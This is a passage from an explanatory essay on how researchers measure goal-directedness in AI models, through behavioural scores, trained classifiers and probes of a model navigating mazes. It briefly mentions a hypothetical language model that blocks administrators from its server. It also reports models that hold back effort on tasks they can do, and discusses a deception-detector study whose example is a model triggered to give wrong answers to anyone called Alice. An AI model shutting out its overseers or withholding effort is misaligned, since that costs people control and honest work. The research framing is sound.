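The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models: three versions of Google's Gemini, three of OpenAI's GPT and two of Anthropic's Claude. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest for goal-directedness. Several models scored about 1 on the cognitive effort task. On information gathering and the combined task, even the best two seemed to score slightly below 1, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan, so they scored lower on the third task.

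Most of the lost effort was in measuring. A single reading of a 9 cm block is typically off by about 0.9 cm, but the average of nine readings is off by about 0.3 cm. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor tower without taking any.

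To check whether the models were just struggling with longer conversations, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed below the level its abilities allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on the four tasks. They also ranked in a similar order on two simpler measures of persistence, which were how often a model measured a block and whether it rebuilt a collapsed tower. This is some evidence that the score measures a stable trait, at least for stacking blocks.

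If a model also holds back on the separate tests, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and its score will be too high. Any attempt to infer ability from behaviour has this weakness. A low score also doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained some of the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of those goals instead.

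Everitt and colleagues tried models that reason at length before answering, but left them out because they often made up the environment's replies. Nobody seems to have published scores for newer models on these tasks, so it isn't known whether current models make fuller use of their abilities.

### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to behavioural measures start with three odd variations on a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. In the first, there is no cheese, so no route is better than any other, and a mouse looking for cheese behaves just like one wandering about. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so it does as well as anything in its position could. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way the mouse goes.

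MEG gives a sensible answer in all three cases. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores 0 for any goal that its choices can't affect, which covers the empty maze. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. But if MEG measures evidence, a score of 0 just means that the mouse's behaviour provides none. The stone has only one option, so predicting its behaviour from a goal can't improve on a random guess. Rajcic and Søgaard are less sure that the proof covers the black hole, because the mouse's choice does affect where it goes. The score is still 0, because both directions have the same utility and the prediction is therefore 50–50 for every value of *β*.

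Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the ability-adjusted measure could, in theory, also deal with the stone and the black hole. As it stands, it gives no score for either, because the actual, random and best possible results are all the same and the formula divides zero by zero.

The empty maze is still a problem, because a hungry mouse might search it thoroughly for cheese and score 0. Similarly, the rats in Bouton's final test got nothing for pressing the lever. Their behaviour was informative because the researchers could compare rats that still liked the pellets with rats that didn't. If hungry mice search an empty maze and well-fed mice don't, that is also evidence of a goal, but MEG doesn't include that comparison.

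### Two mice

A harder objection to answer is that MEG represents a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice want the same cheese and can watch each other, one that walks away from it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to mislead its rival. To tell which, we would need to know what it expects the other mouse to do, which depends on what that mouse expects in turn. Game theorists have methods for several agents, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows.

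One way around this objection is to treat the second mouse's habits as part of the environment and score the first mouse against them. A successful bluff would then raise the first mouse's score, provided the score covers the whole sequence of moves. But the score would be valid only until the second mouse recognised the bluff. The objection therefore still applies to AI agents that deal with people or other agents, since these will adapt to what the agent does.

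Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to observe agents interacting in realistic simulations, without first deciding what goals the agents have. They acknowledge that a simulation may not resemble real use and that the way people use AI agents will keep changing.

### Which cheese does the mouse want?

The last objection is about how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It may want to eat it now or keep it for later. If these goals lead to the same choices, they get the same score.

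Experiments can often separate two such goals. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. Before each test, they could drink freely for 45 minutes, either the flavour they had earned or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the earned flavour than after drinking the other. If they had only wanted something to eat, both flavours should have reduced their pressing equally.

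MEG can score a narrower goal higher than the agent's actual goal. MacDermott and colleagues rewarded an agent in a small grid for reaching any of up to four neighbouring squares. The best strategy was to head for the nearest ones, so the goal of reaching those squares scored higher than the goal of reaching any square in the group. Someone who didn't know the reward could easily have concluded that the narrower goal was the agent's actual one.

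No number of experiments can rule out every more precise goal, so the objection holds in principle. In practice, researchers only need to distinguish between goals when the difference matters to them. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a language model that blocks administrators from accessing its server. Its operators would need to know whether it was trying to keep out everyone or only people it took for intruders, and they could test that.

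### Is a good fit all there is?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes the relation between a system and the framework researchers use to model it, not an underlying property of the system. They base this partly on the philosophy behind MEG. Daniel Dennett held that we can explain a system by its physics, by its design, or by taking the "intentional stance", which means treating it as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. For example, we can often predict a chess program's next move by asking what a player who wanted to win would do, even if we know nothing about its code. MacDermott and colleagues read Dennett as saying that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

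If that is the only justification, several descriptions of a system's goals may be equally good, each for a different purpose. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that someone who accepts this can't also claim to have measured *the* goal inside the system.

They are right about that, but it doesn't follow that goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder, as their title has it. Whether a shoe fits depends on the foot as well as the shoe, but anyone can still check it. Once researchers have specified the mouse's options, the outcome and the utilities, everyone who does the calculation gets 0.19. A mouse that chooses at random cannot get a high score for cheese-seeking. In reply to the same worry, *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the measure makes the interpretation explicit, by stating which candidate goals it is relative to.

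We can't get one number for how goal-directed a system is overall. MacDermott and colleagues admit that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. At one extreme, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of making exactly those movements. They therefore advise against measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. Calling a system "highly goal-directed" means little without specifying the goal and the conditions.

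In practice, the two sides differ little. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using the measures as tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures where those assumptions are reasonable. Someone who accepts Dennett's view wouldn't see their conclusion as an objection, because on that view, having a goal involves nothing more than a good fit.

Heyes and Dickinson care whether an animal's own psychological processes are rational, not just whether its behaviour looks rational. Dennett's approach also counts against the pigeon's pecking being goal-directed, because anyone who predicted it from a desire for food would have been wrong as soon as pecking began to cancel the food. The two views disagree only about a system that passes every behavioural test anyone could devise. An artificial rat that worked like Block's conversation machine would have a stored response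 for every possible history, including every way of spoiling its food. Predicting its behaviour from a desire for food would always work, so on Dennett's view, as MacDermott and colleagues use it, we could credit the rat with wanting food. Someone who thinks a goal must be a state that produces the behaviour would say the rat has no goals, and no further test of its behaviour could settle the disagreement.

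## What does looking inside a system add to a verdict of goal-directedness?

Looking inside the artificial rat would reveal only a table of stored responses, so people who think a goal must be an internal state would conclude that it has no goal. A neural network is harder to judge, because nobody knows in advance what a goal would look like among its activations. One approach is to give a second program examples of systems that are goal-directed and systems that aren't, and have it find the difference.

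### A classifier trained on manufactured examples

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, took this approach. They had no stock of agreed examples, so they manufactured policies by three recipes, which they regard as increasingly goal-directed:

- *Random*: pick an action at random for every state.
- *Dense reward*: give every state or move a random reward, then find a policy that earns close to the maximum.
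- *Sparse reward*: do the same, but with rewards in only a few places.

Sparse rewards are the most like goals in the ordinary sense, because a system may need to take many unrewarded steps to reach a reward. A policy's score is the probability that a more goal-directed procedure produces the policy, divided by the probability that a less goal-directed procedure does.

Suppose a robot can stay or move in each of two rooms. It has four possible policies, so the random recipe produces each 25% of the time. If each room has a random reward, the best policy is to go to the better room and stay there. The dense recipe therefore produces "end up in room A" and "end up in room B" half the time each. Each of these policies scores 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, while never moving and always moving both score 0.

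Larger worlds have too many policies to count, so Xu and Rivera instead mixed equal numbers of policies from two recipes and trained a classifier to estimate the probability *p* that a policy came from the more goal-directed recipe. The score is *p* / (1 − *p*), so a policy with *p* = 0.8 scores 4.

Training a classifier on examples is the paradigm method carried out by a machine. The examples define the concept, and nobody has to say what the goal-directed ones have in common. Training determines which similarities count, much as someone using Tversky's model would choose the weights. But Schwitzgebel could rely on his readers to pick the obvious feature, whereas a classifier will use anything that separates the two sets of examples, including the equivalent of "on the left of the envelope".

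In thousands of small random worlds, the best clue that a policy came from the random recipe was that it often stayed where it was. This made some sense, because a system seeking reward has reason to explore. In the next experiment, which used a simulated taxi that collects and delivers passengers, a classifier learned to distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards from policies trained on dense ones. The researchers then changed 70 to 80 actions in each of several competent taxi policies, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifier's ratings hardly changed. They also hardly changed when the researchers altered every action but kept the taxi standing still in the same situations. Xu and Rivera suspected that the classifier was mainly measuring how often the taxi stood still.

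In both of these experiments, the classifier's input was what a policy would do in each state, not the policy's internals. In a third, its input was the activations of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model made by Meta. Xu and Rivera had trained some versions further on every token (a word or part of a word) of a set of maths problems, and others on ten tokens or one random token per text, as a rough counterpart to dense and sparse rewards. The classifier also worked on versions trained on a different set of problems. It rated the one-token versions as the sparsest, followed by the ten-token versions and then those trained on every token.

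That signal is real, but it may only reflect the training method. Nobody had shown that a model trained on one token per text pursues anything more than its sibling model does. Xu and Rivera admit that they cannot independently check which systems are goal-directed, and that assuming a certain kind of training produces goals would beg the question.

People who want to detect deception in AI systems have the same difficulty. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that evaluating a detector requires examples we can label confidently, which we don't have. One of their cases is a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. It looks deceptive, but it is probably responding to a trigger without trying to make Alice believe anything. Researchers can create enough examples artificially, but the labels are only as reliable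 as the method used to create them.

### A thousand networks and two tasks

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is anything for such a classifier to find. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each to separate one of two different pairs of point clouds. They then tested whether a linear or a non-linear classifier could use a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to identify which pair it had learned to separate. With enough networks for a reliable result, neither classifier did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks, because each goal can be realised in too many ways.

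The result doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because it comes from raw weights, and most probing research uses activations. Weights are unusually hard to compare across networks because, as *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) explains, reordering a network's hidden neurons changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. Ten hidden neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders. A classifier that treats the weights as a plain list could easily miss a pattern that appears in every network but in a different place each time. Most of this problem didn't arise with Xu and Rivera's language models, because they all started as copies of one model.

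Classifiers have also succeeded with weights alone. *Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020) describes 16,000 image-recognition networks trained on five collections of images. Among networks that shared one design, a classifier could identify a network's training collection from its weights fairly accurately. Even a linear classifier did nearly as well when given summary statistics for each layer instead of the raw list of weights. So the failure with 1,000 networks may be due more to the sample size and the form of the input than to goals.

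Still, Eilertsen and colleagues didn't find goals either. Their simple classifier relied most on the first layer, which detects edges, so it depended on how strong the edges were in the training images. Researchers can tell from a network's weights what data it learned from without finding out what it is trying to do, if anything. Few people would say that a network that separates two clouds of points has a goal.

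*Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) describes a way to avoid the ordering problem by feeding every network the same chosen inputs and classifying its responses. But responses are behaviour, so this method does not look inside the network.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues closely studied one model, GPT-OSS-20B. It received a grid written as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position, and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from fully open to dense mazes. When the researchers hid parts of the grid, the model wandered back and forth and walked towards known dead ends, as did the far stronger GPT-5.1. The researchers couldn't tell whether this showed a lack of ability or a lack of purpose, so they dropped that version and let the model see the whole grid.

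Every move was one of the best available on open grids, but only 67% were in the densest mazes. Accuracy also fell from 97% to 79% as the grids grew.

In the grid with two equally short routes, the model reached the goal slightly less often with the useless key present (71% of runs) than without it (76%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't fully override this association.

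They then trained probes to read the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason, classifying each square as agent, goal, wall or empty. A non-linear probe was right about 70% of the time overall and 76% of the time on 11 × 11 grids, the size it decoded best, where a linear probe was right only 39% of the time. The probe nearly always marked the goal's true square as the goal, but it also marked some neighbouring squares and often missed walls. Its best estimate of the agent's or the goal's position was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

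Under Li and colleagues' definition, this map would not be a *learned* world model, because the prompt already contains the grid. That matters less here, because judging whether a move serves a goal requires knowing how the model represents the grid, but not whether it inferred the layout itself.

### A mistaken belief or a missing goal?

Suppose the goal is directly to the right of the agent, and the model moves up. A behavioural measure would count this as a failure to pursue the goal. But if the map in the model's activations places the goal one row too high, moving up is a sensible way to reach it. The model has the goal but is wrong about its location. If the map is accurate, a mistake about the goal's location can't explain the move. The model may have a different goal, or it may have planned badly.

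Arghal and colleagues made this comparison for every move. They had a program work out the best moves on the true grid and on the decoded map.

| Grid size | Moves right on the true grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97% | 90% | 48% |
| 9 × 9 | 95% | 88% | 42% |
| 11 × 11 | 84% | 77% | 74% |
| 13 × 13 | 79% | 79% | 65% |
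| 15 × 15 | 79% | 79% | 60% |

Averaged over the five grid sizes, 58% of the model's wrong moves were correct according to the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The paper doesn't give a baseline for the 58%. On an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal, so a random move would be right about half the time, even on a map unrelated to the model's choice. In a maze with a single route, a random move would be right a quarter of the time, and the paper's figure for the densest mazes was 37%. The proper baseline may be lower, because these moves were already wrong on the true grid, which the decoded map resembles. Pairing the wrong moves with maps decoded from other runs would give a fairer comparison.

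If the decoded map showed what the model believed, the model's moves should also fit the map better than they fit the true grid. The two middle columns show that they fit the map slightly worse at every grid size. Arghal and colleagues also report how many of the moves that were wrong on the map were right on the true grid. From their figures, about 13 moves in 1,000 on the smallest grids were right only on the map, and about 86 were right only on the true grid. On the largest grids, the numbers were about 128 and 131.

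So the probe probably doesn't capture exactly the information that the model acts on. One possible reason is that the model can reread the prompt while it reasons, after the probe has taken its reading. Another explanation, from Arghal and colleagues, is that the program used only the single most likely position for the agent and the goal, while the model may allow for several. When they accepted any move that suited one of several likely positions, the model's moves fitted the map better than they fitted the true grid. But a looser rule would make almost any set of moves fit better.

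The method could help explain the model's behaviour with the key. If the model went out of its way for a useless key even though its map of the grid was accurate, that would be evidence of a real pull towards keys. The probe had no category for keys, so nobody knows yet whether this is the case.

### Changing the activations

Even an accurate map might play no part in choosing moves. To check, Arghal and colleagues took pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. The two grids in each pair had different best moves, and the model had moved well on both. The researchers then copied activations from the first grid's run into the second's to see whether the model would make the first grid's move.

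Copying a single layer never worked in 456 attempts, including those at the places where the probes had found the map. Copying all the layers at once always worked, provided the researchers did it at the symbols for the grid or immediately before the answer. In 144 control attempts, where both grids called for the same move, the move never changed, so the copying itself does not seem to disrupt the model.

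The successful interventions are weak evidence that the model uses the map, because neither isolates it. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid's symbols is close to showing it the other grid, and replacing everything just before the answer is close to giving it the other answer. Unlike the board inside Othello-GPT, this map hasn't passed the causal test for a world model. The information may be spread over many layers, as Arghal and colleagues think, or the probe may be reading a by-product that the model doesn't use. Until someone can change the goal's position on the map alone and show that the model's moves change to match, "it was mistaken about the grid" remains a plausible but unestablished explanation of the wrong moves.

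### Judging goals by beliefs requires a world model

Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. If we know two, we can often infer the third. We can assume that dogs want food, so a dog that ignores unattended food probably hasn't noticed it. With language models, we see the actions but are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires, so many combinations of the two fit the actions. Reading the model's map is an attempt to identify its beliefs, so that we can infer its goal from its actions.

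*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how much this can matter, using the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It describes two world models the AI might have. Both fit everything that anyone has observed, but they make different predictions for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The table gives the chance of a good outcome under each model.

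| | Usual patients, treatment A | Usual patients, treatment B | Patients on the drug, treatment A | Patients on the drug, treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world model | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Second world model | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Suppose the AI gives treatment A to patients on the drug. If it has the first world model, it looks as though it wants them to do badly, but if it has the second, it is trying to help them. However many usual patients we watch it treat, we won't be able to tell which goal it has.

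Programs can learn to infer an agent's beliefs and goals together from its movements alone, but they need training data or assumptions that go beyond those movements. The program in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) was trained on simulated agents whose beliefs and goals were recorded, and it assumes that an agent takes nearly the shortest path to whatever it wants. The paper doesn't argue that behaviour alone would be enough.

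Anyone who excuses a wrong move because of what the system believed has credited it with a world model, so disputes about world models carry over to goal-directedness. Someone who doesn't accept a probe's success as enough evidence of a world model shouldn't accept it as enough evidence of a mistaken belief. The maze study also relied on more than a map. The program that worked out the best moves used the rules that walls block the way and that "up" leads to the square above. Arghal and colleagues took these rules from the grid, not from the model's activations. Someone who uses "world model" in the reinforcement-learning sense would want evidence that the model predicts the results of its moves.

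There is some evidence that the model plans. A decoder using activations recorded before the model reasoned predicted its next five moves exactly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. With activations recorded after the reasoning, the decoder predicted the next move 66% of the time. But guessing that the model would keep going in the same direction would also beat random guessing, and the model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning.

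A system can have a world model without pursuing a goal in that world. Othello-GPT, for example, tracks the board without trying to win. Some kinds of goal-directedness do require a world model, though not all do. A heat-seeking missile can compensate for disturbances without any map of the sky. But if a system has no world model, its errors can't be excused as mistaken beliefs about the world.

### One goal, many mechanisms

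Rajcic and Søgaard object that two systems directed at cheese may look the same but work in entirely different ways inside, and that even a single system may have several mechanisms that direct it at cheese. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives the example of a maze-solving program, which might search the possible routes systematically or follow a good set of rules of thumb. The program's behaviour alone might not show which method it uses.

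This is a serious objection to a single classifier for all systems. If goal-directed systems share no mechanism, we have no reason to expect a classifier trained on the internals of some to work on the others. The objection is much weaker against a study of one system. Arghal and colleagues trained their probe on GPT-OSS-20B and applied it only to that model. If another model stores its map differently, researchers can train another probe and ask the same question about that model's moves.

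For some purposes, we want to know how the mechanisms differ. A program that searches will probably cope when someone rearranges the walls, whereas one with rules of thumb may not. The same article calls a system mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues the goal, which is close to what Carlsmith calls clean goal-directedness. By that standard, the program with rules of thumb pursues its goal only in the behavioural sense. We can record this difference with numbered terms like Chalmers's.

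The objection does mean that failing to find a goal inside a system is only weak evidence that the system doesn't have one. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often makes a certain kind of attack, although nothing inside it represents that kind of attack. The program arrives at each attack separately by searching through possible moves, but an opponent could still rely on the pattern. A goal could likewise be a stable tendency with no single internal state behind it. Finding a goal inside a system and changing it would still be strong evidence that the system has one.

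### Goals that lie partly outside

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that a goal may not be entirely inside the system. In their example, a mouse has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow, so nothing inside the mouse specifies cheese as the goal. Putnam's argument about water has the same form, since what his visitor's word refers to depends on both the liquid back home and what is in the visitor's head.

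Looking inside the mouse can show that it is tracking something yellow, and looking at its surroundings can show that the yellow thing has usually been cheese. Which finding matters more depends on what we want to know. The cheese helps explain how the mouse came to search at all, because yellow things without food value would never have kept it searching. But what the mouse tracks internally is a better guide to what it will do in a new maze with a yellow sponge in it.

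The second case is more worrying for AI safety, and the useless key may be an example of it. If keys usually went with progress in the games the model read about, describing its goal as "making progress" would have fitted its training well but failed to predict its detours once a key led nowhere.

A system might also represent its progress toward a goal rather than the goal itself. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose neurons tracked how far along they were in a task, and they argue that probes for specific goals may therefore find nothing. Arghal and colleagues probed for progress instead, and could read the model's distance from the goal to within about three steps on average. That is imprecise for grids where the whole route is often only a few steps long, and nobody has tested whether changing the model's representation of distance would change how it moves.
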